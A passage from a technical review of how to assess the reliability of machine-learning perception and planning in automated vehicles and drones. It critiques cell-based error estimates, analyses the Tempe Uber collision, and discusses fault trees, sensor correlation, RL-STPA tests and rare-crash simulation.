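Dong and colleagues also tried the model on two more sets of artificial points, one sparse and one dense. All three estimates came out below the network's error on ordinary test data:

| Data | Test error | Average cell error, all cells weighted equally | Estimated error rate | Printed upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 0.0180 | 0.0030 | 0.0049 | 0.004899 |
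| Sparse | 0.0800 | 0.0080 | 0.0083 | 0.008319 |
| Dense | 0.0079 | 0.0047 | 0.0052 | 0.005252 |

The paper calls these networks robust, meaning that small changes to an input rarely change the answer, and claims that the estimate is more informative than the test error. But if the test data come from the operational profile, the estimate and the test error measure the same quantity. In the main example they differ by a factor of 3.7, and the printed upper bound is far below the test error.

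The smoothing is one possible cause. The bumps have a width of 0.2, fifty times the width of a cell, so they blur any fine detail in where the inputs fall. If real inputs cluster along the border between the classes, where errors are common, the blurring gives those cells too little weight. To produce an error rate of 0.0180 from the same cell errors, the cells with errors would need about six times the average weight, but the smoothed profile gives them 1.6 times. Smoothing also spreads some probability outside the square, about 29% for evenly spread points, and neither paper mentions correcting for this.

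Smoothing is a poor explanation for the almost tenfold gap on the sparse data, though. Dong and colleagues describe those inputs as fairly evenly spread, so there is little detail to blur.

Letting the network label the empty cells is a more likely cause. Suppose the true border between the classes is a vertical line at 0.500, the network puts it at 0.518, and inputs are evenly spread. The network misclassifies everything between the two lines, so its true error rate is 0.018. If every cell is empty, the network also supplies the labels, so its outputs match them almost everywhere. The method finds errors only in the column of cells that the network's border cuts in half, and these add up to 0.002, a ninth of the true rate.

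With two classes, this procedure never overestimates the network's error rate in a cell. If the network is right on most of the cell, the vote produces the right label, but if it is wrong on most of the cell, the vote produces the wrong label and the network's errors are counted as successes. Dong and colleagues warn elsewhere that a classifier that labels everything "dog" is perfectly robust but quite unreliable, yet in an empty cell their method would find no errors in that classifier. The fourth assumption rules this case out, but it comes close to assuming that the network makes no serious errors in empty cells.

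The table fits this explanation. The gap is widest for the sparse data, where more cells are likely to be empty, and narrowest for the dense data. But dense data also improve the estimated profile, so this pattern isn't proof. Neither paper reports the two further runs that would separate the causes, one with the true labels in the empty cells and the other with narrower bumps.

### The printed upper bounds

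The printed upper bounds do not match their formula. In the main example, the column labeled as the variance contains 0.000004. The printed bound is the estimate plus 1.96 times this number, but the formula uses its square root, 0.002, which would raise the bound from 0.0049 to 0.0088. The same correction gives 0.0156 for the sparse data and 0.0080 for the dense data. The 2021 paper and the manuscript of the journal article contain the same figures.

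The most likely explanation is that the column heading is wrong. With bumps of width 0.2, no cell can have a probability above 6.4 × 10⁻⁵. Given this limit and the printed cell errors, the variance would be below about 5 × 10⁻⁹ with 100 data points and 100 random samples per cell, and lower still with more data. The printed number is about 800 times larger. If the column actually contains the standard deviation (the square root of the variance), the printed bounds follow the formula.

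Under either reading, the bound for the main example is well below the test error of 0.0180. The calculation covers random variation in the estimates but not systematic mistakes, such as wrong labels in empty cells. An assessor should not use these bounds in a safety case, even with the heading corrected.

### Extending the model to images

A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers. Even splitting each number's range in two would divide the input space into about 10⁹²⁵ cells, too many to test.

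Kernel density estimation works better on 8 or 16 numbers than on thousands, so both papers use a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses an image to a few numbers and then rebuilds it. The robustness tests still use full images. Dong and colleagues rebuild an image from its compressed form and add small random changes to its pixels to explore nearby images. They estimate rare errors with multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, a one-in-a-million event might become six steps, each with a probability of one in ten.

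In 2021, Zhao and colleagues tested the most probable regions for two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (small photographs in ten classes):

| Images | Test error | Average error, regions weighted equally | Estimated error rate | Regions tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.0235 | 0.1066 | 0.0365 | 170,000 |
| CIFAR10 | 0.0853 | 0.2381 | 0.2344 | 23,000 |

At the reported time per region, these runs would take about 20 and 43 hours if the regions were processed one at a time. Zhao and colleagues give no upper bounds for these runs. They suggest choosing regions that cover, for example, 99% of the operational profile and assuming a worst-case error rate for the rest, but they do not report how much of the profile the regions in these runs covered.

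This time the estimates are higher than the test errors, because the networks perform badly on images with altered pixels. In the later article, pixels change by up to 0.3 of the range from black to white for the digits and 0.1 for the photographs. Whether the resulting errors would occur in service depends on how closely the added noise resembles real camera noise. The rebuilt images are also blurrier than the originals. Dong and colleagues note that the autoencoder blurs the less important background, but a cluttered background may cause a pedestrian detector to miss someone.

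The later article replaces the most probable regions with a random sample of regions around the data points, each weighted by its estimated probability. This appears to count frequency twice. Suppose 90 of 100 data points are daytime images and 10 are night images, all in regions of equal size. A random draw already picks daytime images nine times as often. Weighting the daytime images by 0.9 and the night images by 0.1 reduces the night images' share from 10% to 1.2%. If the network fails on every night image and no others, the estimated failure rate is 1.2% when the true rate is 10%. Equal weights would be correct if the data come from the operational profile, as the second assumption requires.

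Dong and colleagues also compared ordinary training with adversarial training, in which developers train the network on images altered to fool it. For CIFAR10, adversarial training lowered the estimated error rate but raised the test error on unaltered images from 0.0854 to 0.1628. An assessor who relied on the estimate alone would therefore prefer the network that misclassifies nearly twice as many of those images.

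### Results on two vehicles

For the underwater vehicle, Dong and colleagues trained the detector YOLOv3 on simulated images of six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and the docking cage. They compressed each image from 256 × 256 colour pixels to 8 numbers. Adversarial training again lowered the estimated error rate, but it also reduced average precision, a score that combines missed and false detections, from 0.92 to 0.85 on test images. Average precision fell most for the docking cage, from 0.91 to 0.71, which matters because the vehicle has to dock by itself.

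Dong and colleagues then used a real wheeled robot that had to recognise five traffic signs. Adversarial training reduced average precision from 0.99 to 0.80 overall, and from 0.99 to 0.52 for the one-way sign. They conclude that a large enough loss of ordinary accuracy can outweigh the gain in robustness and make the detector less reliable.

The article plots the estimated error rates for both vehicles against the number of sampled regions, and the curves level off as that number grows. More sampling would therefore change the estimates little, but they could still be wrong. Comparing them with the share of objects misclassified on new missions would have tested their accuracy.

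The assessment covers only classification. To set the size of the regions, Dong and colleagues first removed images containing more than one kind of object. They left object position, detection timing and tracking to future work. The model mainly addresses one of the pedestrian detector's six failure modes, "wrong class".

### Work since 2023

In 2023, Dong and colleagues doubted that any equally rigorous model made weaker assumptions. The conformal methods of 2024 make much weaker assumptions. They require representative, correctly labelled data, but not cells, a minimum distance between classes or an estimated profile. The 2025 method for segmentation and regression covers outputs that the cell model does not and permits dependent data.

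Dong and colleagues informally describe reliability as generalisability multiplied by robustness. Pai instead proposes including abnormal inputs in the operational profile and splitting the error rate into two additive parts, one for failures caused by disturbed inputs and one for all other failures. This is easier to use with a safety budget because each failure counts once and each part can have its own limit. He has not yet worked out how to measure the rate of failures caused by disturbed inputs.

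Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2024) study how to test trained networks that detect obstacles for driverless freight trains, and they expect their results to transfer to aircraft taxiing, take-off and landing. The test method may transfer, but an error rate measured on a railway cannot, because an airport has a different operational profile.

### Choosing a method

The choice depends mainly on the labelled data that the team can obtain:

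| What the team has | Suitable method | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Many independent encounters from the conditions of use | Direct count | A rate down to about 3/n |
| Labelled encounters in the wrong proportions, plus unlabelled recordings from use | A few large cells, such as wet nights, with correct labels in each | A rate for the real mix of conditions |
| Labelled encounters and an adjustable threshold | Conformal prediction, with a separate count of false alarms | A limit on misses, also down to about 3/n |
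| Few labels and plenty of computing time | The cell model of Dong and colleagues | Regions where the network is fragile |
| Training data only | Generalisation bound | At best, a ranking of candidate networks |

The method in the second row keeps the best idea in the work of Dong and colleagues, which weights each cell by how often it occurs in use, and it doesn't use the network's own output to decide whether its answers are correct. The team has to compute a bound on each cell's miss rate and on the weights, since a cell with no misses in 100 trials may still have a miss rate of 3%.

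The error rate that must be shown limits the choice further. At 95% confidence, a test with no errors needs about 300 encounters to show that the rate is no higher than one in 100, 30,000 for one in 10,000 and three million for one in a million. Showing the target of 6.46 undetected objects per billion hours, from the collision fault tree discussed earlier, would take about 460 million hours without an error. Field data can add to the evidence, but only after the system has entered service.

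Adding a second sensor lowers the failure rate but doesn't make the lower rate much easier to prove. Suppose the braking car meets 3,000 pedestrians, its camera misses 30 of them, and the radar detects all 30. The radar's miss rate on those pedestrians could still be as high as 3/30, or 10%. Multiplying this by the camera's measured miss rate of 1% gives one in 1,000, the same bound as testing the two sensors together (3/3,000). The team can get a lower bound by collecting scenes that the camera misses and testing the radar on those. With 3,000 such scenes and no radar misses, the bound for the pair falls to about one in 100,000, provided the collected scenes are typical of the ones the camera misses in use.

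## Tracing perception errors through to accidents

A miss rate counts every missed pedestrian equally. Whether a miss hurts anyone depends on what kind of object is missed, how far away it is, how long the miss lasts and how the rest of the car responds.

The braking car shows how much duration matters. It travels at 50 km/h, takes ten images a second, should start braking 15 metres from a pedestrian and needs 12 metres to stop. Suppose the detector loses the pedestrian exactly at the 15-metre mark and the radar reports nothing:

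| Images missed in a row | Distance left when braking starts | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.6 m | No impact |
| 2 | 12.2 m | No impact |
| 3 | 10.8 m | 16 km/h |
| 5 | 8.1 m | 29 km/h |
| 10 | 1.1 m | 48 km/h |

Ten consecutive misses that begin when the pedestrian is 60 metres away do no harm, because the detector finds the pedestrian again at 46 metres. Two detectors can therefore miss the same share of images but endanger very different numbers of people.

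The type of object matters partly because of how the car uses the label. Mislabelling a pedestrian as a cyclist adds no danger if the controller brakes for both, but it can be fatal if the software predicts that cyclists will ride along their lane.

### The Tempe collision

An Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but did not correctly predict her path.

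According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software used each object's past positions and a goal based on its label to predict where the object would go. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane got the goal of travelling along that lane. An object labelled "other" got no goal, and the software treated it as stationary. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's past positions.

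| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the through lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's path |

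Herzberg was walking across the lanes the whole time, but the software discarded the evidence of her movement each time it relabelled her. A correct label would have helped only if it had lasted, because the software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk and could predict their movement from their speed only while it kept labelling them as pedestrians.

The timing of the errors decided whether the car could still stop. It was travelling at about 45 mph (20 m/s). In an emergency, the software could brake at up to 7 m/s² and increase the braking by no more than 5 m/s² each second. Stopping within these limits takes about 42 metres, a distance the car covered in 2.1 seconds at 20 m/s. A correct prediction 2.5 seconds before impact would have left just enough room.

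In Molloy and McDermid's example of a late output, the car identifies a pedestrian 1.2 seconds before impact, but according to the NTSB, the software determined at that point that a collision was imminent. It was then too late for the car to stop within its braking limits.

The software's emergency response added to the danger. Uber's developers worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, so the software delayed emergency braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision, the software would only sound a warning and slow the car gradually. The operator, who had been streaming a television show, looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

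Uber later changed the software to take tracking history into account. Fortune (2019) reports that the company told investigators the new version would have identified Herzberg and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact.

### Error sequences as fault tree events

An ordinary basic event such as "camera misses pedestrian" does not specify how long the error lasts. MoSAFE, a method for analysing performance insufficiencies under ISO 21448, lets a fault tree use a pattern of errors over time as an event. The analyst starts with a dangerous behaviour of the car and works backwards through its modules, finding the inputs to each module that would lead to that behaviour.

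In the method's main example, a car travelling at 15 m/s approaches a stationary vehicle. The car plans to brake at 1 m/s² and stop five metres short, but can brake at up to 8 m/s². The analyst adds interruptions in braking to the equations of motion and calculates how long they must last in total to cause a collision. A collision becomes possible at 1.97 seconds. Above 3.57 seconds, it could fall into the highest of four injury classes.

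Solving the equations also shows that the car is most vulnerable to the 1.97-second interruption late in the approach, when it has slowed to about 2.5 m/s and is about eight metres from the vehicle. An interruption of the same length at the start would leave time for harder braking later.

The analyst does not have to examine every combination of interruptions, because one continuous interruption at the worst moment is always at least as bad as several shorter ones with the same total length. With ten time steps a second, the dangerous behaviour is therefore "no braking in at least 19 of 150 steps", rounded conservatively.

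The analyst then traces this pattern back to the detector:

1. The planner fails to brake when the tracker, which follows objects from image to image, reports no vehicle. The dangerous pattern at the tracker's output is therefore also 19 or more misses.
2. The tracker bridges short gaps in the detector's reports. It can remove misses but never adds any.
3. Every dangerous sequence must therefore contain at least 19 misses by the detector.

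The resulting event, "at least 19 misses in 150 images", includes some harmless sequences, so its probability is an upper limit on the probability of the dangerous behaviour. A tester can count how often this event occurs, treating each approach as one trial, without assuming that successive images are independent. The equivalent event for the braking car would be three or more misses in a row from the 15-metre mark.

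Other errors get their own branches. If the car underestimates its own speed, it may brake too weakly. When both kinds of error are rare and independent, the probability of dangerous braking is approximately

$$P(\text{too many misses}) + P(\text{speed estimate too low}).$$

The method's developers tested a version of the model against working driving software in a detailed simulator. They deleted consecutive detections at the worst moment and repeated each test 100 times. The model had predicted that 16 missed images in a row would be safe. In the simulator, 23 caused no collisions, 24 caused a collision in 17% of repetitions, and 27 caused one in every repetition. The model's prediction was conservative mainly because it assumed that the car would accelerate as hard as possible whenever it stopped detecting the vehicle.

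They conclude that developers can control the risk by limiting the probability of 24 or more misses within 56 images. That threshold uses up the whole margin between the model and the simulator. Seeing no collisions in 100 runs is also compatible with a collision rate of up to 3%, so 17 misses would be a safer threshold until someone runs more tests.

The method's main drawback is that each type of scenario needs its own model of the car and the road. Its developers have modelled braking, unwanted acceleration and failure to yield, but not steering errors.

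### From overlooked hazards to accidents

A fault tree gives the probability of an accident on one demand. To estimate accidents over a year, an analyst also needs to know how often demands arise and in what conditions. In *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety*, Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) extend their earlier motorway model to roads with intersections.

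The model has eight states. In each one, the car is either in an intersection or between intersections, above or below 15 m/s, and braking or not braking. It moves among these states at random, at rates estimated from recordings of human drivers. A braking state represents a hazard, which the car may detect at once, detect late or overlook. An accident ends the simulated drive, and counts as serious if the car was above 15 m/s and minor if it was below.

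To isolate perception, Popov and colleagues assume that the car always responds correctly to a hazard it detects at once, and that it eventually notices every hazard it overlooked. They then calculate the probability of an accident in 9,100 hours of driving:

| Probability of overlooking a hazard | Serious accident | Minor accident |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 1.2 × 10⁻³ |
| 10⁻⁴ | About 10⁻⁴ | About 10⁻⁴ |

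At high speed, a given miss probability adds more risk between intersections than inside them, while at low speed the reverse is true. The recordings help explain the high-speed result. Fast-moving cars started to brake 2,870 times between intersections but only twice inside one, although others entered intersections already braking. The paper therefore recommends that developers improve perception on fast, open roads first.

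They also conclude that a car that overlooks only one hazard in 10,000 still compares unfavourably with human drivers. Their perception results do not support this. At an average of 60 km/h, 9,100 hours is 546,000 km, so even the higher miss probability gives one serious accident in about 546 million km. That is within the range they quote for human drivers, who go hundreds of millions of kilometres between deaths. The unfavourable comparison comes from other experiments, in which the planner also makes errors. The model also leaves out accidents that no car could avoid, which the human figures include.

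The accident figures depend heavily on how often an overlooked hazard leads to an accident, which nobody has measured well. In the recordings, cars driving fast on open road typically started braking after about 21 seconds, so 9,100 hours would contain something like a million hazards. A car that overlooked one in 1,000 would overlook about 1,000 of them and have a 0.001 chance of a serious accident, which implies roughly one serious accident per million overlooked hazards. If one in 10,000 overlooked hazards led to a serious accident instead, serious accidents would be about a hundred times more likely.

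An assessor can use a model like this to compare designs or find out which conditions need more testing. Popov and colleagues recommend it for such preliminary assessments. They point out that developers with enough driving data to estimate all the model's parameters accurately could use the same data to estimate the accident rate directly, and more precisely.

### Calculating every state the car could reach

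When perception detects an object but gets its position wrong, engineers can use reachability analysis. They start with all the positions and speeds the car might have, then use its equations of motion to calculate every state it could reach at each later step. The calculation also needs a limit on the perception error, because the controller acts on the perception output. If none of the calculated states involves a collision, the car is safe for the period covered.

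A single limit for the whole drive has to cover the places where perception is worst. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, set separate limits for different parts of the drive:

1. They record many runs with the perception system and controller working together.
2. They divide the car's possible states into regions, using some of the runs to choose boundaries that separate large errors from small ones.
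3. In each region, they find the largest error in each remaining run. Conformal prediction turns these values into a limit that a new run will exceed with probability at most αᵢ.
4. They choose the αᵢ so that they add up to the total allowance α, which is 5% in their tests.
5. They put the limits into the reachability calculation.

If xₖ is the car's true state at step k and Xₖ is the calculated set of states, the result is

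$$P(x_k \in X_k \text{ at every step}) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

They compared this with an existing method that varies the limit over time. One test was Mountain Car, a standard simulated problem in which an underpowered car climbs a hill, here using blurred images. The other was a one-tenth-scale racing car that takes a corner using lidar. The table compares the settings that gave each method its smallest sets:

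| Result | Limits by region | Limits by time |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, total size of the sets | 4.36 | 5.51 |
| Mountain Car, computing time | 256 hours | 48 hours |
| Racing car, total area of the sets | 2.456 m² | 2.469 m² |
| Racing car, guaranteed distance from the wall | 20.95 cm | 19.82 cm |
| Racing car, computing time | 212.5 hours | 195.5 hours |

Smaller sets are better because they are less likely to include collisions that could not happen. For Mountain Car, the new method made the sets a fifth smaller but took five times as long. For the racing car, which is closer to a real vehicle, the method added about a centimetre of clearance.

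The 5% allowance is also far too loose for most safety budgets, because it applies to each run and a run of the racing car lasts five seconds. If an assessor reduced the allowance to 2 × 10⁻⁴, the budget for missed signs in the aircraft example, and divided it equally among nine regions, setting a finite limit in each region would take about 45,000 runs. Geng and colleagues used 1,000 for the racing car.

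The guarantee also holds only if new runs come from the same conditions and use the same controller. A new controller may take the car through places where perception is worse, so developers would have to record the runs again.

Engineers can also work back from safety to the perception errors that the car can tolerate. A perception contract specifies, for each true state of the car, the set of outputs that perception may produce. The real perception system must stay within this set, and the controller must keep the car safe whichever permitted output it receives. Testers can use the contract to sort errors, because any output within it is harmless to that controller, even if it looks very inaccurate.

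Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, use the same idea while the car is driving. When perception reports a distance, their software works out which true distances could have produced that report, and the controller acts on the most dangerous one. In 45 simulated cruise-control scenarios that had led to safety violations, the correction kept the car safe in 33 and made the corrected journeys 2.8% longer on average. They attribute the 12 failures to errors that their method, which learns from data, had not fully covered.

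### Weighting errors by their effect on the plan

A tester with thousands of recorded errors needs a quick way to decide which ones to investigate. Planner-weighted metrics weight each error by how much it changes the plan. To measure the change, the tester runs the planner twice on the same scene, once with the true objects and once with the detector's output.

For a planner that assigns a probability to each possible action, one suitable measure of change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

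$$D=\sum_a p(a)\,\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)},$$

where p(a) is the probability of action a given the true objects, and q(a) is its probability given the detector's output. D is zero if the error leaves the plan unchanged. With invented figures for a planner that can only brake or continue, three errors compare as follows:

| Error | Probability of braking, true objects | Probability of braking, detector's output | D |
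|---|---|---|---|
| Misses a pedestrian in the path | 0.99 | 0.05 | 2.91 |
| Misses a pedestrian on the far pavement | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.004 |
| Reports a pedestrian on an empty road | 0.01 | 0.95 | 2.91 |

This metric weights one of the first two errors about 700 times as heavily as the other, whereas an ordinary miss rate would count them equally. But the metric gives the missed pedestrian and the false report the same weight, even though braking needlessly on an empty road is much less dangerous than hitting someone. To make the weight reflect harm, a tester can simulate what happens after the error and use the speed at impact instead, as in the table for the braking car.

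The metric also inherits the planner's faults. If a planner ignores pedestrians away from crosswalks, its plan will be the same whether or not the detector finds them, so every such miss will score zero. The weights can change whenever developers update the planner, even if the detector stays the same.

D is best used to select errors for closed-loop tests, in which the car's response changes what its sensors detect next. The tests should also include a random sample of low-scoring errors, in case the planner should have responded to them. D should not be used in a fault tree because it is not a probability.

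### When the camera and radar miss together

If the camera and radar in the braking tree each miss one pedestrian in 100, and their misses are independent, they both miss one in 10,000. If the radar instead misses 20% of the pedestrians that the camera misses, the probability is

$$0.01 \times 0.20 = 2\times10^{-3},$$

which is 20 times higher. The correlation coefficient between their misses is only 0.19 in this case, so a correlation that looks weak can remove most of the benefit of a second sensor. The effect grows as the sensors improve. If each missed only one pedestrian in 10,000 and the coefficient stayed the same, joint misses would be about 1,900 times as common as independence would predict.

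An analyst can show this in the tree by adding a basic event for shared causes, such as a parked van that hides the pedestrian from both sensors. In this example, the shared event would have a probability of about 1.9 × 10⁻³. An OR gate combines it with the output of the existing AND gate, and the analyst lowers the separate miss rates under the AND gate to about 8.1 × 10⁻³ each to avoid counting the same misses twice. The shared event is a single point of failure that the original tree did not show.

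Two sensors can also fail together without a specific shared cause. Suppose 10% of demands occur in difficult conditions, where each sensor misses 8.2% of pedestrians, and each misses 0.2% the rest of the time. Each sensor then has an overall miss rate of 1%. Even if their misses are independent within each set of conditions, both sensors will miss the same pedestrian in about 6.8 of every 10,000 cases, nearly seven times the 1 in 10,000 found by multiplying their overall rates. The analyst should multiply the rates within each set of conditions first, then average the results, weighted by how often those conditions occur.

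Separate sensors can still fail together if they share software. Uber's car had lidar, radar and cameras, but combined their data to classify each object. The rule that discarded past positions applied after this step, so the extra sensors offered no protection against it. The braking car's radar has its own processing and can trigger the brakes alone. If a later version merged the two sensors' outputs in a single tracker, an error in the tracker could stop the car from braking even when both sensors had detected the pedestrian.

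Zeller's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning* shows such shared steps in a fault tree analysis of a small Siemens rover with a camera network and ultrasonic sensors. Each component, including the software that merges the sensor data, has its own section of the fault tree. The sections contain hardware failures and "deficiencies", which combine a weakness of the component with the conditions that expose it. The minimal cut sets show which combinations lead to a collision or an unintended stop. Zeller does not assign probabilities and lists quantifying the deficiencies as an open problem.

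The 20% in the braking example is invented, and the accident models described above offer no measured figure to replace it. Popov and colleagues treat perception as a single unit, while the MoSAFE example assumes that missed detections and speed errors are independent. The makers of the braking car would have to measure the overlap themselves by recording what both sensors do on the same demands. With 10,000 pedestrians, the result might be:

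| | Radar detects | Radar misses |
|---|---|---|
| Camera detects | 9,820 | 80 |
| Camera misses | 80 | 20 |

If the misses were independent, about one joint miss would be expected, and four or more would occur only about 2% of the time. The 20 observed are therefore overwhelming evidence that the misses are related. The fault tree should use the joint rate directly, which is estimated at 2 × 10⁻³ with a 95% upper confidence bound of 2.9 × 10⁻³.

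A table with no joint misses would not prove independence, because the upper bound on the joint miss rate would still be 3 × 10⁻⁴, three times the rate expected under independence.

The same table works for two networks that process the same images. They can share more causes of error than a camera and a radar do, including glare in the image, gaps in the training data and labelling mistakes. To test whether shared training data contribute to joint misses, developers can retrain one network on a separately collected and labelled set and see whether the number of joint misses falls.

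Both tests need a record of the pedestrians that does not depend on the sensors under test. If the team builds this record from the camera and radar recordings, it will omit any pedestrian both sensors missed, and the count in the bottom right cell will be too low. Dummies placed at known positions on a test track avoid this problem, though the team still has to show that the track resembles the streets where the car will drive.

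## Assessing learned planning and decision making

An automated vehicle can detect every road user and still crash into one. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested the open-source driving software Autoware in a simulated town and gave it the true position of every other vehicle. Autoware still crashed several times, in places such as roundabouts, because it had the right of way and did not slow down for drivers about to pull out in front of it. These crashes involved no perception errors, so the rate at which a perception system misses objects could not have predicted them.

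### Why plans do not have an error rate

Pai's error rate per input requires one correct answer for each input, but a planner often has several. Behind a parked van, a car can wait or pull out, and both may be safe. Developers often score planners in open-loop tests, which compare each planned path with a human driver's recorded path. If the human pulled out, the test counts waiting as a large error. It also scores a 30 cm deviation from the human's path the same whether it takes the car towards an empty verge or towards a cyclist.

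An open-loop test also returns the car to the recorded path before each new plan, so the planner never has to recover from its own mistakes. If a planner turns the car 0.1° too far left every second at 50 km/h, the car is only about 2 cm off the recorded path after one second. On the road the errors add up, and after ten seconds the car is 1.3 metres too far left. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* describes how such errors compound in planners that learn by imitation. Once the car strays from where human drivers go, the planner has few examples to learn from and makes further errors.

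Harm can also result from a series of individually acceptable choices. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that lingers in another driver's blind spot. The car may break no rule at any moment, but the longer it stays there, the more likely the other driver is to cut in on it.

Closed-loop tests deal with all three problems because the planner's commands move the car and the tester judges the outcome of the whole run. The two kinds of test can rank planners very differently. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for seven planners, and the one with the smallest open-loop error had the second-worst closed-loop driving score. The paper reports a rank correlation of −0.36 between error and driving score,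 but its printed figures give −0.14. A value of −1 would mean that smaller errors always went with better driving. With only seven planners, neither value is distinguishable from zero.

Newer open-loop scores also check each plan for collisions, departures from the road and progress. Across eight planners, one such score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the closed-loop score, but its collision component had a correlation of only 0.45, compared with 0.83 for its progress component. The closed-loop score penalises slow driving, so the planner with the best collision component ranked only fifth. For a safety case, testers should count collisions and near misses separately instead of relying on either overall score.

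### RL-STPA

Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, build closed-loop tests into a hazard analysis for planners trained by reinforcement learning. Whereas DeepSTPA looks for unsafe control actions inside the network's layers, RL-STPA treats the network as a black box and finds loss scenarios by experiment:

1. The team lists losses, hazards and safety constraints, as in ordinary STPA.
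2. It splits the mission into phases. Developers still train the planner on the whole mission, but they test each phase separately.
3. It lists the unsafe control actions for each phase.
4. It disturbs the conditions, for example by adding sensor noise, delaying the actuators or increasing the wind, and records which runs fail.
5. It links the failures to the unsafe control actions and derives operating limits and changes to the training.
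6. Developers retrain the planner, and the team repeats the analysis until the remaining failures are acceptable.

The example is a simulated drone that delivers a package in a forest. It must stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles and deliver within 0.5 metres of the target. The mission has three phases: take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. Senczyszyn and colleagues report results for obstacle avoidance, where the drone starts at a fixed distance from a tree and must reach a point on the other side.

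The team lists four unsafe control actions for this phase. The drone may fail to avoid an obstacle, take avoiding action when nothing is there, act too late, or turn away too weakly. They attribute most of the failures to turning away too weakly. But they report that in stronger wind the drone's responses were sometimes too weak and sometimes too strong, and the fourth action covers only the weak ones. Every reported test includes at least one tree, so none could show whether the drone takes avoiding action when nothing is there. To test for that, the team would have to fly the drone through empty space.

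The fixed starting point is another limitation, because in a real mission the drone may leave the navigation phase too fast or at an awkward angle. Testers can cover these cases by recording the drone's states at the end of one phase and starting tests of the next phase from them.

### What 20 runs can show

The table gives the reported success rates for a single tree. The paper mentions 20 runs for several of its tests, and every rate is a multiple of 5%, so each rate probably comes from 20 runs. The last column gives the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate, assuming 20 runs.

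| Wind | Successful runs | Upper bound on failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 14% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% | 14% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% | 22% |
| 9 m/s | 55% | 65% |
| 18 m/s | 40% | 78% |

Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in winds of up to 4.5 m/s if the obstacles are like those in its basic training. One failure in 20 runs is weak support for that conclusion. Even if the true failure rate is 5%, a drone that encounters ten such trees in a forest has a 40% chance of failing at one or more of them, assuming the encounters are independent. If the rate is 22%, the chance is over 90%.

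The conclusion also conflicts with the paper's own safety constraint, which requires the drone to stay at least 0.25 metres from a tree. With one tree and no wind, the mildest conditions tested, the drone came closer than that. Such a breach of minimum separation is the first hazard on the paper's list, but every run still counted as a success because the drone got past the tree. With a cluster of three trees and no wind, the success rate fell to 90%, and a forest has many such clusters.

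The tests are still useful for finding weaknesses. The fall between 4.5 and 9 m/s is sharp enough to identify wind as a serious problem without hundreds of runs. Some of the failures at 18 m/s may not be caused by the planner, because that wind is faster than the drone's permitted top speed of 15 m/s. Flying a conventional controller through the same tests would help separate bad decisions from impossible conditions.

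For retraining, the developers added training stages at each wind level, with three million time steps per stage, and penalised the drone for getting too close to obstacles. Senczyszyn and colleagues leave the results to future work, so they do not show whether the changes helped.

Retraining can make a planner worse. In *ContinualDrive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) updated two driving planners with recordings of seven types of traffic situation, one type at a time. One planner, PlanTF, had a smaller open-loop error than the original after six of 12 runs, but its closed-loop scores were worse after all 12. Before one run that updated all its parameters, PlanTF passed 32 of 56 closed-loop scenarios. Afterwards, it failed 19 of those 32 and passed only four of the other 24. Replaying old examples during training reduced the decline in performance, but no method measurably improved either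 planner in closed loop.

These planners learned by imitation, so the results may not transfer to a drone trained by reinforcement learning. The results still show why the repeat test should include the scenarios that the old planner passed. For the drone, this means testing it in still air again after training it for wind.

### Simulating rare crashes

A planner on the road has to fail far less often than one run in 20. In the intersection model by Popov and colleagues, a planner failure rate of 10⁻⁵ gave a worst-case accident probability of more than 3% in 9,100 hours. A rate of 10⁻⁶ reduced that probability to well below 1%, but they expect such a rate to be very hard to demonstrate.

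Simulation is cheaper than driving, but plain sampling is still slow. If a planner fails with probability p, the relative standard error of an estimate from n independent runs is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}.$$

Estimating a failure probability from simulation with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 100 observed failures, or 10⁸ runs if the probability is 10⁻⁶. At ten seconds of driving per run, those runs amount to 32 years of simulated driving. Much less reliable systems also need many runs. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) calculates that a controller for the Go2 robot that fails 3.6 times in 10,000 runs needs about 280,000 runs to produce 100 failures.

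Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by making dangerous conditions more common in the simulation and correcting for this afterwards. Let P(x) be the probability of a traffic situation x in real driving and q(x) its probability in the altered simulation. Testers draw n situations from q and estimate the crash probability as

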